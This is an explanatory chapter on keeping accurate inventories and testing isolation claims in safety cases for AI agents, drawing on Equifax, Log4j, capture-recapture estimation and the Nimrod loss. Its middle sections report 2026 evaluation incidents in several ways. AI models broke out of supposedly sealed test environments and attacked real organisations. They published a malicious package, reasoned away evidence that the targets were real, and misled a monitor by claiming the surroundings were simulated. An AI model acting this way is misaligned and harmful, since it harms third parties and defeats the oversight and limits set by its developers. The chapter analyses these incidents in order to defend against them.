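A complete inventory alone might not have prevented the Equifax breach, although the House committee called it "entirely preventable". Even if someone had known that the portal used Struts, someone would still have had to update it, and a 2015 internal audit had found that Equifax relied on an "honour system" for installing security fixes. Listing the databases would not have separated them from the portal either.

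### Log4Shell: a component inside other components

In December 2021, organisations around the world had to search their systems for Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to record their activity. A newly public flaw in Log4j, nicknamed Log4Shell, gave attackers an easy way to take control of a machine. The search was broader than Equifax's search for one framework on its own servers, because Log4j might be inside almost any software or device an organisation owned.

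The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that examined major cyber incidents, traced the Log4j flaw to a feature that a member of the public contributed in 2013 (*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, 2022). An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers on November 24, 2021, but someone else made it public before the maintainers had released a fix. Defenders then had to find and update their copies of Log4j before attackers reached them.

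There was no comprehensive list of Log4j users, because anyone can download it for free, and developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. A company might have bought a product whose supplier used a package containing Log4j, with no mention of Log4j on the invoice or in the manual. Suppliers had the same problem, so a customer who asked one might have to wait while the supplier searched its own products.

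The usual records provide only a little information about the coding agent's logging service. A cloud bill might list the service, and network records would show other machines connecting to it, but neither would show which library writes the logs. Somebody has to examine the software itself to find that out, and even a scanner may miss a copy of the library that a developer has renamed or merged into a larger file.

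Network records were also difficult to interpret because security researchers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems at the same time as attackers. The board reports that defenders struggled to tell the two apart.

One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its Log4j response, just to protect its own networks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 16 people working full-time for a year. The figure covers the whole response, not only the search for Log4j. The board adds that such efforts delayed other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities.

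Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, so organisations had to update it again. Those that had recorded where they found the library the first time could go straight back to those places, while the others had to repeat the search.

The board found that the organisations that responded best already understood their use of Log4j. They also had technical staff and mature procedures for managing equipment, judging risks and organising a response. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their success came from the inventory, since a company that keeps good lists probably does other things well too. Few organisations responded this well or as quickly as necessary.

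The board recommended that organisations develop the capacity to maintain an accurate inventory of their IT equipment and applications. It was more cautious about SBOMs. It called for better tools and easier adoption, and suggested that the government explore a baseline requirement for software transparency among its suppliers. The call for better tools is still relevant, because in late 2025 SBOM generators still produced substantially different results for the same software.

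To fix every copy of Log4j, a company needs both kinds of lists. An SBOM can show that a product contains Log4j, and an equipment and application inventory can show that the product runs on 14 of the company's machines.

By July 2022, the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used Log4j, and attackers appeared to have exploited the flaw less than many experts expected. But many organisations did not collect information about such attacks, and no authoritative source tracked them. The board interviewed or requested information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals in 90 days, but it acknowledged that it had not reached some sectors, such as medical devices and home networking equipment. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

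### AI tools that employees adopt on their own

Log4j was hard to find because it was buried inside approved products, while an unapproved AI tool can go unnoticed because it needs no purchase or installation. An employee can paste company code into a free chatbot through a web browser, and a scan of the employee's computer will show only the browser.

Network records are more useful here, since they can show connections to known AI services. But they may not distinguish an approved account from a personal one with the same supplier, and they will miss an employee who uses AI on a phone over a mobile network. The records also barely change when a supplier adds an AI feature to an approved product, because the address, the account and possibly the price stay the same, even though the company now depends on another model.

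Many published figures on unapproved AI come from surveys by companies that sell software for finding or blocking it. These companies have a commercial interest in large numbers, so readers should check who they surveyed and what they counted as "unapproved". Survey answers may also be inaccurate, because employees may not know their company's rules or may not want to admit breaking them.

Even a neutral survey of employees would not show whether any unapproved tool can change the coding agent's safeguards, which a safety case needs to establish. If 40% of a company's engineers said they had used an unapproved chatbot, that question would remain open. A single unlisted agent with a key to the shared code could matter more than hundreds of people using a chatbot to edit their emails.

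The team can get a more relevant answer from its own records by listing every key that can change the shared code or the safeguards' rules, finding the program or person using each one, and checking whether the machines involved connect to AI suppliers. This would still miss a tool that uses an engineer's ordinary login, so the team should also ask engineers what they use. They are more likely to answer frankly if they can keep a useful tool after the team has checked it.

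### Estimating how many components are still missing

After several searches, the team will have found some unlisted components and will want to know how many remain. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see all at once. In the capture-recapture method, they catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included most of the population.

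A safety team can treat each search as a catch. Suppose one search finds 120 components and another, carried out independently, finds 100, with 80 in common. The first search found 80 of the second search's 100 components, or 80%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 120 components are 80% of the total, so the total is 150. In general:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search ÷ found by both

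The two searches have found 140 different components between them (120 + 100 − 80), so about 10 of the estimated 150 (120 × 100 ÷ 80) are missing. If they had only 20 in common, the estimated total would be 600 (120 × 100 ÷ 20). They would have found 200 different components, leaving about 400 missing.

By a standard calculation, chance could move the first estimate by about 8 components in either direction and the second by about 200, even when the method's assumptions hold. A small overlap therefore indicates that many components are missing but gives only a rough idea of how many.

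Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. The defects each inspector finds are treated as a separate catch, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as a recapture. If the estimate suggests that many defects remain, the team can inspect the document again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate.

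That is a reason to be wary of relying on two searches. The threshold of four may not apply to inventories, because two automated searches differ from two people reading the same document. But four kinds of records are available, so the team has little reason to stop at two.

With more searches, the team can use the jackknife estimator, which Briand and colleagues recommend because it allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it is:

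estimated total = number found + (searches − 1) ÷ searches × number found by only one search

If four searches find 140 different components, and 24 of those turned up in only one search, the estimated total is 140 + ¾ × 24 = 158, so about 18 components are still unlisted. The reasoning is that if many components turned up in only one search, all four searches probably missed some others.

### Shared blind spots make the estimate too low

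The basic formula assumes that every component is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 200 components, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. Two searches each find 100 components, made up of 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, both searches find 81 of the same easy components and one of the same hard ones. The formula gives a total of 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122. Together the searches have found 118 different components, so the team would conclude that only four are missing, when 82 are.

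The formula does not count kinds of components that neither search can find. Two programs that read the same lock file might produce identical lists, and the formula would then estimate that nothing is missing, however many hosted services the agent uses. Equifax's scans on March 9 and March 15 used different tools, but both missed Struts on the portal, so agreement between them was not evidence that the search was complete.

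The searches should therefore rely on different kinds of evidence, such as host scans and credential logs, but they must be able to find the same kinds of components. If one search can find only software libraries and the other only hosted services, their results will not overlap, and the formula will divide by zero. The team can avoid this by estimating each kind of component separately, such as machines and accounts, using records that could plausibly contain all or most components of that kind.

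The system also has to stay much the same between searches. If the team scans hosts in March and checks the cloud bill in June, machines added or removed in the meantime will reduce the overlap between the two lists.

### Mismatched names make it too high

Inconsistent names can inflate the estimated number of missing components. Suppose the two searches in the first example have 80 components in common, but 20 of these have different names in the two lists. The team would count an overlap of only 60, and the estimated total would rise from 150 to 200. The team would also count 160 different components instead of 140, so the estimated number missing would rise from 10 to 40.

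Entries for components that no longer exist have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of the 100 components in the second search are left over from software that the company has removed, and the first search correctly omits them. The correct counts are then 120 and 80, with 80 in common, so the estimated total should be 120, not 150.

This is a serious obstacle to using SBOMs from two different generators. If each list had 100 components, the 3% and 49% agreement figures for GitHub's and Microsoft's tools on Java projects would produce estimated totals of more than 3,300 and about 204. Before making an estimate, the team should check by hand a sample of the entries that seem to appear in only one list, to see whether they are in the other under a different name.

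Studies of software inspection have found that capture-recapture can estimate too few or too many faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that it underestimated the remaining faults because its assumptions did not fully hold, and proposed correcting the estimates with data from past experience. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* examined requirements documents from a university project course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped in deciding whether to inspect again. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that individual estimates can be far too low or far too high.

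A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, once the team has ruled out naming problems. A low estimate is a weaker reason to stop, because the searches may all have missed the same components. The estimate also counts every component equally, regardless of how much risk it poses. If ten are missing from the coding agent's inventory, nine might be harmless text libraries and the tenth might be the script that bypasses the action filter.

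## Testing the claim that a system is isolated

An isolation claim is a claim that a system has no route to certain other systems, such as the internet. A team can search bills, logs and network records for unlisted routes, but it can also test the claim directly by trying to connect. One successful connection refutes the claim, because it shows that a route exists.

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The people running some of those tests believed the models had no internet connection, but nobody had checked carefully enough.

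### Anthropic's tests in a supposedly sealed environment

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can find and exploit security flaws. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic runs these exercises without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, to learn what the model can do without them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

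Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI developers, built the environment for some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but some machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

In six runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Four of those runs affected a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, the model published a malicious software package in a public archive. The archive removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. In the remaining run, the model broke into a company's internet-facing application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.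 Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on July 30.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one part of its report and to a "misconfiguration" in another. If somebody set up the network wrongly, only an inspection or a test of the network would have revealed the mistake. If Irregular's staff thought the exercise allowed internet access and Anthropic's staff thought it did not, comparing the two companies' written descriptions might have been enough. A connection test would have revealed the open connection in either case, because its result doesn't depend on what anybody intended.

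The exercise also depended on no real company having the same name as its fictional one. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but missed a little-known domain. The shared name would have done no harm if the isolation had worked, but because the connection was open, it led models to a real company.

### The list of exposed runs was incomplete too

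Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and had found the three incidents by the next day.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a spot check of transcripts was unlikely to find any of them. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have needed to read roughly 55,000 runs, about 39% of the total, and they would still have had to recognize the incident. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a test from an affected machine could have revealed it before the first run.

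The inventory of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Anthropic had compiled it quickly, using AI agents to search for relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's systems. This brought the total to seven runs.

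The fourth incident happened in January 2026, while the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. The model involved found the same open connection as a model in one of the first three incidents. Models were therefore able to use that connection on dates at least two months apart, and no routine check caught it.

A team can compile a list of exposed runs by starting with an empty list and adding each run it believes was exposed, or by starting with every run and removing those it can show were sealed. If the team overlooks a run, the first method treats it as safe and the second treats it as exposed. The second method takes more work but is better suited to a safety case, because the team has just learned that its beliefs about which runs were sealed were wrong.

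After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic moved towards the second method. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

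Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that detected only half of all incidents would still find a given set of four about one time in 16. The scan could also detect only connections that left signs in a transcript, so it would have missed any open connection that no model tried. A claim about incidents of "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out milder ones. In a separate review of its own internal tests, Anthropic found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

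Using Claude as the reviewer adds another doubt. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitoring systems on the transcript of the malicious package incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. With the model's written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large scan did find this incident, but the same kind of claim might have caused it to miss one that nobody already knew about.

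Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. Broad access matters because an investigator who sees only the transcripts a company selects cannot tell whether the selection is complete.

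### One supplier, several developers

Other customers had the same problem with Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it of an incident on July 29. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access, and one exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta also disclosed a breach during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

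At least three developers therefore relied on isolation that the same supplier had failed to provide. Several large companies used the environment without reporting trouble, but this was weak evidence that it was isolated, because each company could have been relying on Irregular, or on the others, to have checked.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Logs from these exercises are full of attacks that the models are supposed to carry out, so an attack on the wrong target is hard to spot. The firm also typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer within 48 to 72 hours. These facts help explain why reviewing the logs failed, but not why nobody found the connection beforehand, since finding it would not have required reading any logs.

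The two companies also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. A customer could drop a single faulty scenario and keep using the rest, but if several scenarios had an open connection, the customer should distrust the whole environment until somebody has tested it. Anthropic's account is more detailed, so it is safer to assume that the fault was widespread.

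Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had given conflicting explanations for the shared name. The firm blamed human oversight, said the domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can match names in old exercises. Its plan to recheck exercises before each run would directly address only the last of these. Woodward also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular gave no total number of incidents and no criteria by which outsiders could verify its improvements.

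Some of the criticism goes too far. Irregular's post does say whether anyone had notified the third parties, although The Record wrote that it did not. Still, to support an isolation claim, a customer needs dated test results that show which machines the supplier tested and how, not just the supplier's statement that it has fixed everything.

### When the connection is deliberate

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had trouble with internet access that it had deliberately given to agents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, involving seven models and two simulated networks. AISI provided the access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also disabled the developers' filters.

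Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

A complete inventory would not have prevented this. AISI knew about the connection and wanted it open, but had not spelled out what the agents were allowed to do with it. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

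When a test gives agents internet access, its safety case needs a claim about how they use it, for example that they only download tools from approved sites. A connection test cannot support that claim because it would only confirm that the connection works. The team would need a list of permitted sites and actions, a control that enforces it, and a monitor that detects violations. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

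The connection also let earlier runs affect later ones. One agent left public messages and accounts on a code-hosting site, and later agents found and used them. Each run was sealed off from AISI's other systems, but all the runs could reach the same public website. A team that wants to treat runs as independent trials has to test for this kind of link too.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on July 28, three days after the first unauthorized actions, when general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to watch each evaluation as it runs.

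### A route through a listed service

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. An internal service that OpenAI itself had installed, which supplied the models with software packages, became an unintended route out. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

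The invented coding agent's package mirror does the same job. The agent's safety team lists the mirror in the inventory and knows that it connects to a public archive, but assumes in the safety case that only approved software passes through it. Looking for unlisted components would not test this assumption. An isolation test therefore has to include the services on the inventory, especially those meant to link the inside with the outside.

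OpenAI also had difficulty confirming that it had shut everything down. According to its technical report on the incident, all workloads using the family of research models involved were reported shut down by July 23. Staff then found another checkpoint from that family, a version of the model saved during training, and shut it down on July 29. A developer needs a complete list of a model's copies to establish that it has stopped them all. This checkpoint had little traffic, so it would have been easy to miss in a search focused on the busiest workloads.

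OpenAI concludes that a company cannot establish a security guarantee once and then rely on it, because several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. It recommends using AI agents to keep trying to break a system's most important guarantees.

### Did the network fail, or the models?

Anthropic initially described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this view, models that had been told they were in a simulation had some reason to treat everything they found as simulated.

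By September, Anthropic had also found misaligned behaviour. It identified biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which published the malicious package. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs after only about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but did not significantly change its behaviour. It abandoned its original route only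 when told unambiguously that the system it was contacting was real.

By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the four runs against one company, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, it continued to interact with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a notice to those systems that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented much of the harm.

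These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through a transcript, after the model had taken many steps, and other AI models graded much of the output. Even so, they make it hard to accept Irregular's view that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

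Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly right, since models with no connection could not have reached those companies, however badly they reasoned. But OpenAI's incident shows that a model may also find a way through a barrier that was in place.

The choice of explanation affects what a safety case can assume. A team that blames only the network might fix it and still expect a model to stop once it realizes that a target is real. One of Anthropic's models did stop during an incident, but it usually carried on when researchers replayed that incident, so a control case should not rely on a model stopping itself.

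The incidents also show a problem with telling a model that it is isolated. Anthropic's prompts stated this as fact although it was untested, and some models then used the statement to explain away evidence that it was false. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the network is misconfigured. Such instructions are only a weak safeguard, though. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

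### A procedure for testing isolation

On August 31, Anthropic published rules for partners who test its models without the usual filters. The rules require partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. They are a good starting point, and the procedure below adds steps that would have helped in the incidents above.

"The environment is isolated" is too vague to test. The team should first write the claim as a list of every allowed outside connection, so that finding any other connection would refute it. By default, Anthropic allows one, to the service that runs the model, and wants the access keys for that connection kept outside the environment. The invented coding agent would need a slightly longer list, including the package mirror's connection to the public archive.

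| When | Who tests | From where | What counts as failure | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a series of runs | One person from the supplier and one from the customer, neither of whom built the environment | Each kind of machine inside, and each service those machines can use | A reply from any outside address that is not on the list | The owner of the safety case, who withholds approval |
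| At the start of each run | An automatic check that the model cannot alter | The machine the model is about to use | An unlisted reply, or a check that does not finish | The person in charge of the tests, who keeps the run from starting |
| During the run | A monitor outside the environment, with a person on call | The network boundary | An unlisted connection, or a gap in the records | Someone with authority to stop every run |
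| After a change to the network, tools or model | The same two people as before the series | The changed part and everything connected to it | An unlisted reply, or a result that differs from the last test without explanation | The owner of the safety case |

The engineer who built an environment knows which routes are closed and will tend to test those. An outsider is more likely to try something the builder forgot. The customer should not leave all the testing to the supplier, because the isolation claim is part of the customer's own safety case. Each company should name the person who signs off the result, so that neither assumes the other has done it.

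The test has to run inside the environment, because a copy of the network settings may show only what somebody intended. The tester can send harmless requests to several outside addresses that the company controls and check at the other end whether any arrived. The tester should also run the same test on a machine with internet access. If no requests arrive from that machine either, the test is broken and can't show that the environment is isolated.

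Indirect routes need a different test. For the coding agent, the team could put a marked, harmless file in the company's shared code and see which programs read it over the following month. The nightly backup job would read it on the first night.

Simple connection tests find connections that somebody left open, but a capable model may find routes that these tests miss. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model should have instructions to stop and report any success. People must supervise the test closely, and the environment should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sealed environment. A control case also needs other testers, because a model that is trying to cause harm might find a way out and not report it.

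If a team tests 300 randomly chosen environments and finds no open connections, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are open. Over 141,006 runs, 1% would be about 1,400 exposed runs. Checking every run would take little extra computer time. A five-second check would add about 196 hours in total across all the machines, while each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

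Before the model starts, the team should confirm that the task has a solution within the permitted limits and that the model can give up. An impossible task gives a model more reason to look for an outside connection, though it doesn't create one. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

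Any reply from an unlisted outside address, even an error message, counts as a failure because the request must have got out to produce it. This is true even if nobody used the connection or the outside service is harmless. The team should stop every run in the same environment, preserve the logs, find out how the connection came to be open and look for other routes before resuming the tests.

The monitor should end the run and alert a person when it detects an unlisted connection. It should rely on network activity, because a model's written account of where it is running may be wrong. If the monitor stops recording, the run should stop too.

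In 2026, word of the open connection spread slowly. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. AISI detected its problem on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. A supplier that learns of an open connection should alert every customer who uses the environment the same day, even if it does not yet know the cause, so that they can stop their own runs.

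The owners of any outside systems that a model reached also need to know quickly, because they may need to change passwords and may not have noticed the intrusion. The team should give them the times and addresses involved so they can search their own logs. It must also inform whoever approved the safety case and any regulator entitled to know. A contract with the supplier should name all these contacts before the first run and set a deadline for reaching each one.

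## Judging and updating a case whose inventory may be incomplete

Searches and isolation tests improve an inventory, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the safety case while doubts remain. The British Ministry of Defence made a serious mistake when it faced that decision for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, spent two years investigating the loss for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, entered a compartment low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct.

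Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a ministry project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that proper care at this stage would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

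Their list included the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, a fire involving the duct. BAE Systems had left it "Open", meaning nobody had shown it to be under control, and "Unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. The company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

The safety case won approval because nobody checked it carefully. According to the review, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately withheld how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place "during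 a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

An inventory can be wrong because nobody knows about a component, or because somebody knows and the information never reaches the people who write and approve the safety case. The Nimrod's problems were mostly of the latter kind. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the British regulator for military flying, compares the safety case with the real aircraft:

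| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the compartment detected and suppressed fires | No such system existed there | Anyone who inspected the compartment |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none | Maintenance staff |
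| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 alone | Maintenance staff |
| No hazard from a fuel valve just ahead of the compartment | Fuel could spill from the valve during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage | Anyone who read the reports of earlier spills |

None of the engineers or other staff at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

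If the fuel came from an overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The valve released fuel and the duct carried hot air, as designed. A list that included both parts would not have revealed the danger unless it also showed that fuel from the valve could reach the duct.

More searching helps when nobody knows what is missing, but if people already know, the safety team needs to ask them, and somebody has to read the answers. For the coding agent, the team could simply show the inventory to the engineers who use the agent and ask what is wrong with it. The author of the restart script would probably spot the omission quickly.

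Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, give front-line operators and maintainers a major role, and keep the documents short and proportionate. Each type of aircraft would have one case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. He also wanted to call the documents "risk cases", to emphasize that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and its regulator's manual still uses the term "safety case".

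### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She sees a problem in the method itself, because people who have to write such an argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to keep out of a safety case.

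An inventory is especially vulnerable to this bias because testing a listed component can strengthen the argument, while searching for unlisted components can only leave it intact or weaken it. A team with a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer testing.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case rules for North Sea oil platforms, defends the method in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about confirmation bias but says that this is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thinks Leveson gives too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve hazard identification. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations in such a structured way.

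Wilkinson has a professional stake in these systems, and he agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies have examined whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also defend the method, say some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

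Leveson's criticism does not show that another method would do better. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an online debate with her, one contributor mentions companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under safety case rules and in civil aerospace certification, and sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat them.

Wilkinson's remedy is sound, but it needs reviewers who read the case, can inspect the system and have the power to refuse approval. The Nimrod had an independent adviser in name only, which gave no protection. OpenAI's plan for a dissenting report assigns the challenge to another team, but that team works for the same company.

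### Four responses to a doubtful inventory

Suppose the coding agent's team has now found the restart script, the rented server, the settings server and the nightly backup job. The team deletes the script, shuts down the rented server and adds the other two to the inventory. It also adds two systems it had overlooked, the public software archive and the server that holds the shared code. The inventory has grown from 12 entries to 16, and the team suspects that more are missing.

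The team could search further for missing components. This is the only response that improves its knowledge of the system, but each search tends to find less than the one before. If ten components are missing and each week of work finds half of those that remain, three weeks will find about nine. That search would take three weeks of staff time and delay the release, and the one component left may be the most dangerous.

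It could also block by default anything that is not listed. The network would refuse every connection not on an approved list, the agent's machine would run only approved programs, and the agent's access keys would work only from approved machines. An unlisted component would then stop working, and the person who depended on it would probably complain. Before enforcing these rules, the team could record what they would have blocked, for long enough to include monthly jobs, and correct the list.

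Blocking can greatly reduce the damage from an unlisted route. As before, let *u* be the share of dangerous actions that bypass the action filter and *q* the share of the others that the filter misses. If the new rules stop a share *b* of the actions that bypass the filter, then:

share missed = (1 − u)q + u(1 − b)

With *u* at 5%, *q* at 1% and *b* at 90%, the share missed falls from 5.95% to 1.45%. As with *u*, a value of *b* based on ordinary traffic would not hold against a model that is trying to cause harm.

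Blocking interrupts work. The coding agent has to run the new programs it writes in order to test them, and no list can include those programs in advance. The team would have to allow them inside a sealed test area. Engineers will ask for other exceptions, and each one weakens the rule. Blocking also does not prevent misuse of an approved connection, such as the package service through which OpenAI's models got out.

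The team could also limit the harm an unlisted part could do by giving the agent an account that can read and change only the projects it is working on, with keys that expire every evening. If a forgotten copy of the agent were still running, its old keys would be useless the next day. Limits like these can also protect things nobody has listed. For example, an agent that cannot change files outside its own projects cannot delete the old file that the unlisted billing program needs.

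Access limits make some legitimate work slower, since an engineer whose task involves two projects may have to request access twice. They also depend on knowing what each key gives access to. At Equifax, the attackers got from three databases to 48 others with passwords they found along the way. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but some harm is irreversible, such as a code leak.

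Finally, the team could narrow the claim to what its evidence supports. The narrower claim is easy to write, but the company may lose much of the benefit it wanted from the agent because the remaining engineers have to wait. People may also ignore the new limits. A claim about one team's use of the agent doesn't cover the risk if the whole company uses it anyway, so the team needs a control that enforces each restriction.

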